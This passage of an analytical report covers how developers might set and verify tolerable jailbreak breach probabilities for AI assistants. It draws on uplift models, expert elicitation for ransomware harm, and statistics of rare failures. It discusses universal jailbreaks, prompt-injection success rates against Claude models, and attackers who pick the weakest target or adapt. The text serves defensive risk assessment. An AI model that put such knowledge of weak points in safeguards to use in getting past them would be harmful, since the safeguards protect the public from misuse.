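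The equations also use a single figure for the damage, D, but if an assistant helped a novice choose a deadlier plan, each success would kill more people. A developer can make the other assumptions conservative by choosing its inputs carefully, but for these two it would have to change the equations.

### When safeguards fail after release

Safeguards that were strong enough at release may not stay that way, since many more people attack them afterwards. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer follow three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, and it keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, then within one month it repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

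They chose one month arbitrarily, as a stand-in for however long a developer would conservatively need. To check whether one month is short enough, they simulate a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the pace an unguarded assistant allows. In the invented example, a novice three months into an attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, the same as after one month with an unguarded assistant. Two more months without safeguards raise it to 1.5%.

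Because attempts take months, the risk climbs gradually after the jailbreak appears, as novices make progress, and then levels out at a higher value. With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, the risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within one month would be in time.

The month starts when the developer identifies the danger, which could be well after somebody finds the jailbreak and begins to use it privately. With three months in total, the developer has two to notice. The three-month figure also depends on how far below the limit the risk was at release. If an assistant's estimated risk was already 90% of the limit when it was released, a small increase would cross it.

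Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. That seems doubtful for a jailbreak that gets into the news. But newcomers would need time too, so a wave of new attempts would add little to the risk in the first weeks if the attack really is slow. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their response before release.

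### Working backwards from the limit

To find out how strong the safeguards must be, it helps to simplify the uplift model. Suppose that each novice either never gets past the safeguards, and has the same chance of success as with no assistant, or gets past them completely, and has the same chance as with an unguarded one. The breach probability is the chance of the second outcome, and the added harm is then:

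Added harm = attempts × damage × added success chance × breach probability

The added success chance is the difference between the unguarded assistant and no assistant. Rearranging gives the target value:

Largest tolerable breach probability = accepted added harm / (attempts × damage × added success chance)

The earlier hypothetical example assumed 100 attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per success, and an assistant that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1.1%. If every novice got past the safeguards, the assistant would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator who accepts one added expected death a year would therefore require a breach probability of at most 0.1%, and one who accepts ten would require at most 1%.

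| Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Added success chance | Accepted added deaths a year | Largest tolerable breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 percentage point | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 percentage points | 1 | 100% |

The numbers in the table are invented. A tenfold error in the number of attempts, the damage, or the added success chance changes the answer tenfold. In the last row, the unguarded assistant adds only one expected death a year, so the developer needs no safeguards and can base its safety argument on the model's lack of dangerous ability.

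A breach probability of 0.1% means that, with 100 attempts a year, one novice gets past the safeguards every ten years on average. Each of those novices has an additional 1-in-100 chance of succeeding, so the assistant causes one extra attack, with 1,000 deaths, every 1,000 years. This is lax by the standards of other industries. The Dutch limit for a nuclear accident that kills 1,000 people is one in a billion a year, which with these inputs would require a breach probability of one in a billion. British regulators consider an accident of that size in the transport of dangerous substances unacceptable if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and meeting that limit would require a breach probability of 0.01%.

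The safeguards in the earlier example, which tripled the time a novice needs, reduced the added deaths from 1,000 to 200. That is as bad as a breach probability of 20%, which is 200 times the 0.1% that the regulator would tolerate.

The breach probability covers a novice's whole project, so a developer can't compare it directly with the per-attempt success rate that red teams usually report.

The simplified version also treats every breach as complete, which overstates the harm if a jailbreak unlocks only some of the answers. A developer has to decide whether a jailbreak that works on a fifth of the requests counts as a full breach, a fifth of a breach or no breach. When the AI developer Anthropic proposed its own scheme for its Fable 5 model, it noted that "there is no agreed-upon framework for describing a given jailbreak's severity".

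### The same calculation with estimated inputs

Anterola and colleagues run this calculation for cyberattacks, assuming a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. They divide the attacks into ten kinds and estimate how much harm of each kind the model would enable if the public could use it freely. For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that AI adds 20%, that 12% of the additional attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000, which comes to $19.2 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year.

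If society accepts $1 billion a year, the safeguards may leave at most 1.5% of the exposure that free public access would create ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). For $500 million, the limit is 0.7%. Exposure includes more than the probability of a breach, because it combines how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave them, how fast they can use it, how often monitoring misses them, and how much leaks out in other ways, such as through theft of the model. By the same estimates, ordinary safety filters would leave 58% of the exposure, and restricting access to vetted users would leave about 0.5%. But Anterola and colleagues say that they have no source for these percentages and that an auditor would have to measure them.

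The $1 billion figure comes from a Californian law, where it refers to the damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues use it as a yearly total, most of which comes from crimes far too small to meet the legal definition. So the calculation shows what a yearly limit of $1 billion would require, but the law doesn't set such a limit.

The estimate of harm scales with total cybercrime damage, which Anterola and colleagues put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The tolerable exposure would be about 7% if the damage were $100 billion and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion. Other errors affect the result less. For attacks on large company networks, they get a success rate of 60% from one test and 8.4% from multiplying estimates for each step of the attack, and they don't resolve the difference. Using the lower rate would raise the tolerable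 exposure only from 1.5% to 1.9%, because nearly three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and other routine crime, a share that is itself one of their modelling choices.

The uncertainty is far larger for biological attacks. Righetti used case studies, interviews and a survey to estimate his inputs for lone attackers. He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year now, and at 14,000 if AI systems could coach many more people through the planning and laboratory work and developers added no safeguards. If one added death a year is acceptable, the difference of 12,000 deaths allows a breach probability of about 0.008%. But his 90% range for the 14,000 estimate runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. If added deaths make up the same share of the total across that range, the tolerable breach probability runs from about 0.1% down to 0.0004%, a 250-fold range that developers can hardly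 use as a design target.

### One threat, one attacker, one deployment

A target calculated this way holds only for the threat used to calculate it. If, again with invented numbers, two trained teams a year make an attempt instead of novices, the assistant adds ten percentage points to their chance of success, and a success kills 100,000 people, then an unguarded assistant adds 20,000 expected deaths a year. The limit of one death now requires a breach probability of 0.005%, twenty times stricter than for the novices. The target must be slightly stricter still to leave room under the limit for deaths caused by novices. The teams may also be better at evading safeguards, so the same safeguards could have a higher breach probability against them.

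The unit of harm can also differ between threats. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year. Neither the number of attackers nor the damage per attack can be taken from the work on epidemics, so a breach probability low enough for one threat could be much too high for the other. The target probability also depends on how the assistant is released, since restricting it to vetted users reduces the number of attempts.

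The method suits slow attacks with many steps. When a project takes months and needs dozens of answers, safeguards can delay it at every step, monitors get many chances to notice it, and the developer has time to fix vulnerabilities. Clymer and colleagues warn that a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question. The time-based equations are also less useful when an attacker needs only one or two answers, because a single lucky jailbreak could provide them.

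Threats with many different routes to harm are also difficult, because no set of test requests can cover every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get answered, or especially close to harmless ones. If the red team can't get those answered, it probably can't get the others answered. That seems reasonable, but the developer would need evidence that the chosen requests are easier to get answered than the rest.

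The equations are least suited to software that attacks by itself, because both calculations estimate the number of attempts from human behavior. Anterola and colleagues caution that when autonomous attacks run at machine speed, this number may depend on the AI's ability and no longer on how many people want to attack. In that case, knowing how much time a novice is willing to invest would help the developer very little.

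Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to the details. Their argument is convincing when the estimated harm is far from the limit. The safeguards that left 200 added deaths a year in the example would meet the limit of one only if the estimate of harm were 200 times too high, for instance if novices made one attempt every two years instead of 100 a year. An expert who is sure that attempts are more common than that can reject those safeguards without knowing the true number.

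The calculation is much less convincing when it allows a breach probability of 0.1% and the developer's safeguards have one of 0.08%, because small, defensible changes to the inputs would reverse the result. The developer could guard against this by being cautious about every input, but doubling its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the added chance of success would make the target eight times stricter. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this conservative would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

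## Expert estimates that turn test scores into expected harm

No test of an AI system directly measures the number of attempts or the other inputs to a tolerable breach probability. One option is to ask experts what a given test score would mean for real attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The paper came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, with co-authors from companies and universities.

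Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who sends small companies false invoices to a state that steals weapon designs. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that hackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so they estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step worked, then multiply these chances.

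Every factor has a value for a world without AI. Most also have values that depend on an AI system's score on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

One of the nine models covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In this model, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees.

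Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by starting from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger criminal operators. They assume that about 200 are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and lock the data, and that 29% of the rest get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs. They estimate a gang's yearly attempts at 150 from its working hours, 350 from past successes and 400 from how often it must succeed to stay motivated, and they settle on 200.

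Each of the nine uncertain steps has at least an even chance of success, but the chance that all nine succeed is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly to recover its systems. Without AI, the expected damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

To account for AI, the experts estimate each factor again, assuming that the criminals have a system that can solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. Someone then has to convert a real system's score into a difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of in late 2025 was from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which found the flaw in five tasks. Murray and colleagues had ranked the tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47, and the ranks of these five add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated Codex as able to solve all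 14, although it had solved only two of them.

The benchmarks also fit some steps badly. Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom, because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could lock the files. They admit that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Murray and colleagues ran one with nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 they approached. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each factor at each of five difficulty levels. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with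 an unusually good record of predicting events, before giving their final answers. The study took eight weeks, cost about $10,000 and covered only the ransomware model.

Much of the disagreement was about whether a lack of technical skill holds criminals back. Some experts argued that AI would bring in few new gangs, because joining a ransomware operation takes money and a reputation that AI can't supply. One operator had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

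The answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, than for the chances of success. For quantities, the spread also grew as the tasks got harder. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which may explain part of the difference.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts' stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to their distance from the group average. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

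For the other eight risk models, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Both groups started from the same baselines, mostly between 50% and 80%, which left them little room to disagree and makes their agreement less informative. For quantities, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was much larger than the simulated one, in places by more than a factor of ten.

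The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, although the prompt stated that it could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine risk models, attackers with the AI of late 2025 caused less damage than attackers without AI. Murray and colleagues attributed this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges of their estimates, which excluded high values and so lowered the average.

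*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating language models as substitutes for expert panels. It cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios agreed moderately with human ratings but tended to be higher. Murray and colleagues found that models' estimates of quantities tended to be lower than human estimates, so a developer can't correct simulated estimates by a standard amount.

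### From the estimates to a target value

The table below multiplies the most likely value of each factor. The columns with AI use the simulated experts' values.

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.95m |
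| Damage per year | about $100m | about $260m | about $590m |

This multiplication is only a rough guide, because the most likely values of several uncertain factors don't generally multiply to the most likely total. Murray and colleagues instead draw random values from each factor's full range, 100,000 times. With the AI of late 2025, the most common total is $103 million a year, and 90% of the totals fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion. The $103 million shouldn't be compared with the $102 million baseline to judge AI's effect, because at least one of the nine uncertain steps often comes out low in the simulation, making the most common chance of success 1.6% rather than the 11% in the table.

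All nine models assume that criminals can use the AI system without restriction. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the estimated harm by the probability that an attacker gets such access, which is roughly the breach probability. Suppose a regulator accepts $15 million a year of added damage from this kind of ransomware. Based on the table, the AI of late 2025 would add about $160 million, so the regulator could tolerate a breach probability of about 10%. For a system that masters both benchmarks, the limit would fall to about 3%.

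These limits come from the simulated experts. The two kinds of estimator differ by up to roughly a factor of ten. If the true increase were ten times larger, the 10% would become 1%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Asking about the steps or about the total

Critics of this approach would rather describe a new AI system to the experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year. The experts could then use everything they know about the system, not just two benchmark scores, and allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out.

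The main effect missing from these estimates is that attackers and defenders react to each other. Under the ransomware model's most likely values, a gang's yearly income from ransoms would rise from about $2 million without AI to about $5 million with the AI of late 2025. Yet the number of gangs rises only from 10 to 12, which seems too small an increase when income more than doubles. Companies that lose more money would also buy better defences, and software makers could use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. The critics think that any of these reactions could change the total by more than the details the experts spend weeks on.

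SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. The critics don't think agreement is a good reason to prefer narrow questions. They argue that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with the way the organisers combine the steps, and the formula hides that disagreement. The researchers answer that experts given one broad question may each picture a different attack, so the spread in their answers would reflect different readings of the question as well as different opinions about the risk.

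The researchers also point to a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities that favours dividing a question into parts, though the studies it cites for this date from 1988 to 1996. But they accept that multiplying the estimates for each step may lose whatever accuracy the narrower questions gain, and that the failure to model reactions is probably the method's biggest drawback. They could add links between the factors, for example between profit and the number of attacks, but the experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. The researchers would like to ask the undivided question too and use the answers to check the divided estimates, but they haven't yet had the time or money.

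The critics have a good case when it comes to setting a target value. The formula for the tolerable breach probability uses only the total added harm, so a direct estimate of that total would work just as well if it were more accurate.

Dividing the estimate into parts lets other people correct it. For example, Murray and colleagues took from one source the figure that 40% of gangs both steal and lock data, while other sources they cite found data theft in more than 80% of ransomware cases. If most of the gangs in those cases also locked the data, the model would have about twice as many gangs and twice the yearly damage. A reviewer who knows the ransomware business can make that correction without redoing the rest. The critics also want experts to explain their reasoning, if necessary with rough models of their own, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

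### Checking the estimates against events

Murray and colleagues could check part of their baseline. Their ten gangs together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this line of crime collected as much per person, the total would be around $600 million. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated worldwide ransom payments at $813 million in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, but they are not fully independent, because the estimate that 30% of victims pay also comes partly from Chainalysis.

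They had no such check for the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues say no objective data links a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors. Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive, can't include a state's best hackers, and only cover systems that already exist. When SaferAI published the models, it had not compared them with records of real incidents. The AI-assisted attacks of 2026 might now make that comparison possible for the late-2025 estimates.

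Some Delphi-style methods give more weight to experts who perform better, usually on test questions with known answers. Murray and colleagues weighted their nine experts equally. Test questions could show how well an expert estimates how often phishing works, but they are much less useful for judging how well the same person would estimate the effect of an AI system that nobody has built yet. There is no past AI-assisted epidemic to test experts on, so nobody can check whether their 90% ranges for such events would contain the true value nine times out of ten.

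Estimates can be useful before anyone can test them fully. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Four years later, it withdrew its support for parts of the study. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the large ruptures that worried regulators, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults. The engineers had the advantage of failure records for ordinary parts such as pumps and valves.

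Averages also give little information about the worst cases. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate average damage, and they acknowledge that experts struggle to account for rare catastrophes in such estimates. Their results are therefore of limited use for a rule like the Dutch nuclear formula.

A larger panel would make the result depend less on which experts agreed to take part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts from around the world. But adding experts can't make up for evidence that none of them have.

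SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it has chosen a more qualitative approach for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The cyber method starts from how often an attack happens now and estimates how much AI would change that. Murray and colleagues point out that for an attack nobody makes today, the numbers of attackers and attempts without AI would both be zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero.

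## How small a failure rate testing can confirm

Even if experts agreed that a breach probability of 0.1% was tolerable, the developer would still have to show that its safeguards achieve it. A test in which every attack fails may not show this, because a small test can easily miss a rare failure.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves an upper bound of about 3/n when n is large.

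After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such trials. The 95% describes the test, not the particular system. If many systems with a failure rate above the limit took the test, at most 5% of them would pass.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 0.1%. If the developer fixes the problem and continues, it is testing a different system, so strictly the trial count starts again from zero.

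Safe systems can also fail the test. A system with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a system would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

### A certificate that needs far more trials

Some statistical methods need many more trials to support the same claim. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for high-risk AI systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then estimates the failure rate from samples and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

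For a margin of error t at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5/t² trials, while the exact calculation for a clean test requires about 3/t. The difference is enormous when t is small:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, exact calculation | Clean trials, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

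Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as a coin toss. Test results vary much less when only one trial in 1,000 fails. A sharper version of the inequality accounts for this, and it matches the exact calculation when a test finds no failures.

Levy and Perl apply their certificate to a car's automatic braking system, using aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They say a developer can calculate in advance how many samples are needed to confirm that rate with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion samples, while the exact calculation requires 4.6 billion. At a million images a second, testing would take about 73,000 years with Hoeffding's inequality and 77 minutes with the exact calculation, though 4.6 billion independent images of pedestrians would be hard to find. Levy and Perl admit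 that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and could make developers abandon models that are safe enough.

Their method makes many small random changes to each image, records how confident the network is in its best wrong answer, and fits a normal curve to these scores to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. In a check on sentences with random typing errors, the estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of 5% or 6%, but the error is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl also report that language models' scores often don't follow a normal curve in tests like this one, and the formal guarantee doesn't hold in those cases.

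### From one attempt to a whole campaign

If each attempt has the same chance q of success and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one breach in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Keeping that probability to 0.1% over 50 attempts requires a q of at most about 2 in 100,000. The developer would need about 150,000 test attempts with no successes to confirm a rate that low.

The developer could instead test 3,000 complete campaigns of 50 attempts each. This also takes 150,000 attempts, but the result holds even if attempts within a campaign influence one another, as long as the campaigns are independent. At Clymer and colleagues' minimum of two weeks per attempt, testing 3,000 campaigns with human volunteers would take more than 115 years of work, so in practice a developer has to use automated attackers or make an assumption about how attempts combine.

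### Why repeated attempts do worse than the formula predicts

The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attackers' success rate as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. For independent attempts that each succeed 4.7% of the time, the formula gives about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

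Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) says that Gray Swan's test covers agents that use software tools. The card gives separate results for coding. The later card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, has results from a newer Gray Swan test. In every case, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts:

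| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10% after 200 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The rows can't show whether the models improved, because the tests use different attacks. Anthropic stopped using the older Gray Swan test after several Claude models scored close to the maximum.

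The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets are much easier to attack than others. If 63% of the targets in the tool-use test have a 7.5% chance of failing on each attempt and the rest never fail, the average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%. Applying the formula only to the vulnerable targets gives an overall success rate of 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. These figures almost exactly match Gray Swan's results, although other mixtures of targets would also fit the three numbers.

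The Opus 5 card has more direct evidence. In a test where the model operates a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded (about 15 of 2,800), all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded in about nine of the 14.

The average of 0.54% therefore doesn't describe any of the scenarios. In the vulnerable one, the success rate was about 7.5%, so an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. In each of the other 13, the 200 attempts without a success rule out only rates above 1.5%. At 1.5%, an attacker with 50 attempts would still have a better than even chance of succeeding.

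For a target picked at random, the simple formula overestimates the breach probability in these tests. But a real attacker may concentrate on the weakest target. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which would push the breach probability above the formula's prediction. In the coding test of Opus 4.5, the attacker refined its attacks over the 200 attempts and still did much worse than the formula predicts, so the differences between targets seem to have mattered more than the learning.

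### Rare failures at scale

The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Confirming a failure rate of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and that rate would still produce 1,000 failures per billion uses.

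*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this calculation to four language models. Each model received 90 prompts from a safety benchmark and, at the least random setting, answered each prompt 100 times. Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers at a rate of 5,361 per 100,000, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at a rate of 1,262 per 100,000.

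The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma's failure rate is about four times higher than GPT-OSS-20B's if only harmful answers count, 11 times higher if Broadwater also counts answers to prompts that the model should have refused, and 2.5 times higher if he adds gibberish, which GPT-OSS-20B produced fairly often. A target failure rate would need an equally precise definition of failure. The rates also apply only to prompts that test safety. Multiplying them by all the uses of a model would greatly overstate the number of failures, because most people ask for nothing dangerous.

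Broadwater treats the answers as independent, but warns that this is an approximation and may understate the uncertainty. The expected number of failures is the same whether or not the answers are independent, though the failures may come in clusters. Because the 9,000 answers come from only 90 prompts, they are also much weaker evidence about new prompts than answers to 9,000 different prompts would be. Even if a model had answered all 90 prompts safely every time, it could still handle about 3% of similar prompts badly.

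### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures without running a test as large as the deployment. Their method relies on models sometimes answering a request they had refused if someone sends it enough times. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query the query's elicitation probability. Even if the model refuses all 1,000 queries in a test, the elicitation probabilities show how likely the worst queries were to get a harmful answer.

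The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

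Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1-in-100-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. The method would predict that it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, giving a 1-in-100 chance for the worst query in 10,000 and a 1-in-10 chance for the worst in 100,000.

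To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made predictions from small subsets, and compared them with results from larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

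The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of these errors were in tiny probabilities, though, and the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that assumes a normal distribution of scores was off by an average factor of about 250, and 72% of its forecasts were too low.

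The forecasts also give a better way to combine attempts with different chances of success. Jones and colleagues use each query's own elicitation probability, rather than one average rate, to calculate the chance that at least one of many queries gets a harmful answer. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to work. With 1,000 test queries, their estimates of this combined risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

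Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that only a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

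Such forecasts are useful as warnings because developers can fix a problem before it appears in use, but they are too inaccurate to confirm a target of 0.1%. If a forecast of 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be 1%, and the method doesn't yet provide a margin of error. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would require six.

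### Two layers of protection

A developer can also try to reach a low failure rate by combining safeguards. If two layers each let 3% of attacks through and fail independently, only 0.09% get past both, but if they fail on the same attacks, 3% do. About 100 clean trials are enough to show that one layer lets through less than 3%, so two such tests seem to establish 0.09% if the layers are assumed to be independent. Confirming 0.09% without that assumption, by testing the layers together, takes about 3,300 clean trials.

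The Opus 5 card describes two layers of protection for web browsing. One inspects the data that the model reads, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic says that they "fail independently" because they act at different points. That is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but the same unusual attack could still fool both. With both layers on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. This is a strong result, but by the rule for clean tests, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The browser test gives no separate result for each layer, so it can't show whether they fail independently.

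The coding results suggest that one layer's performance can depend on the other. Adding the layer that inspects incoming data cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 5 by about two-thirds, from 0.56% to 0.18%. The same kind of layer cut the rate for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, by only about a tenth, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The attacks that got past Mythos 5 may have been harder for the extra layer to detect. But each percentage comes from a few dozen successes or fewer in a handful of scenarios, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

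Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, calculate limits for layered systems without assuming that the layers fail independently. In a care robot, for example, one layer checks the plan, another checks the surroundings and a third controls the movements. The robot is safe only if all three work. If each works 99% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time, however the failures overlap. For the same failure rates, more overlap makes the robot safer, because there are fewer occasions when any layer fails.

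Shared failures have the opposite effect when an attacker has to beat two filters in sequence. Without knowing how the failures overlap, the developer can say only that the pair lets through no more than the better filter alone, 3% in the example. Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on the same language model may fail at the same time. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models learn from much of the same text.

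### Attackers choose their own inputs

All these bounds and forecasts assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. Levy and Perl therefore limit their certificate to random disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens, within a stated range. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

Someone trying to misuse a model searches for an input that works. Suppose that one in a billion random requests contains a trick that always defeats the safeguards. A test with three million random requests would almost certainly find no failures, and the developer could correctly say that the failure rate is below one in a million. But an attacker who found the trick would succeed every time. Jones and colleagues' work has a similar limitation, because they studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers.

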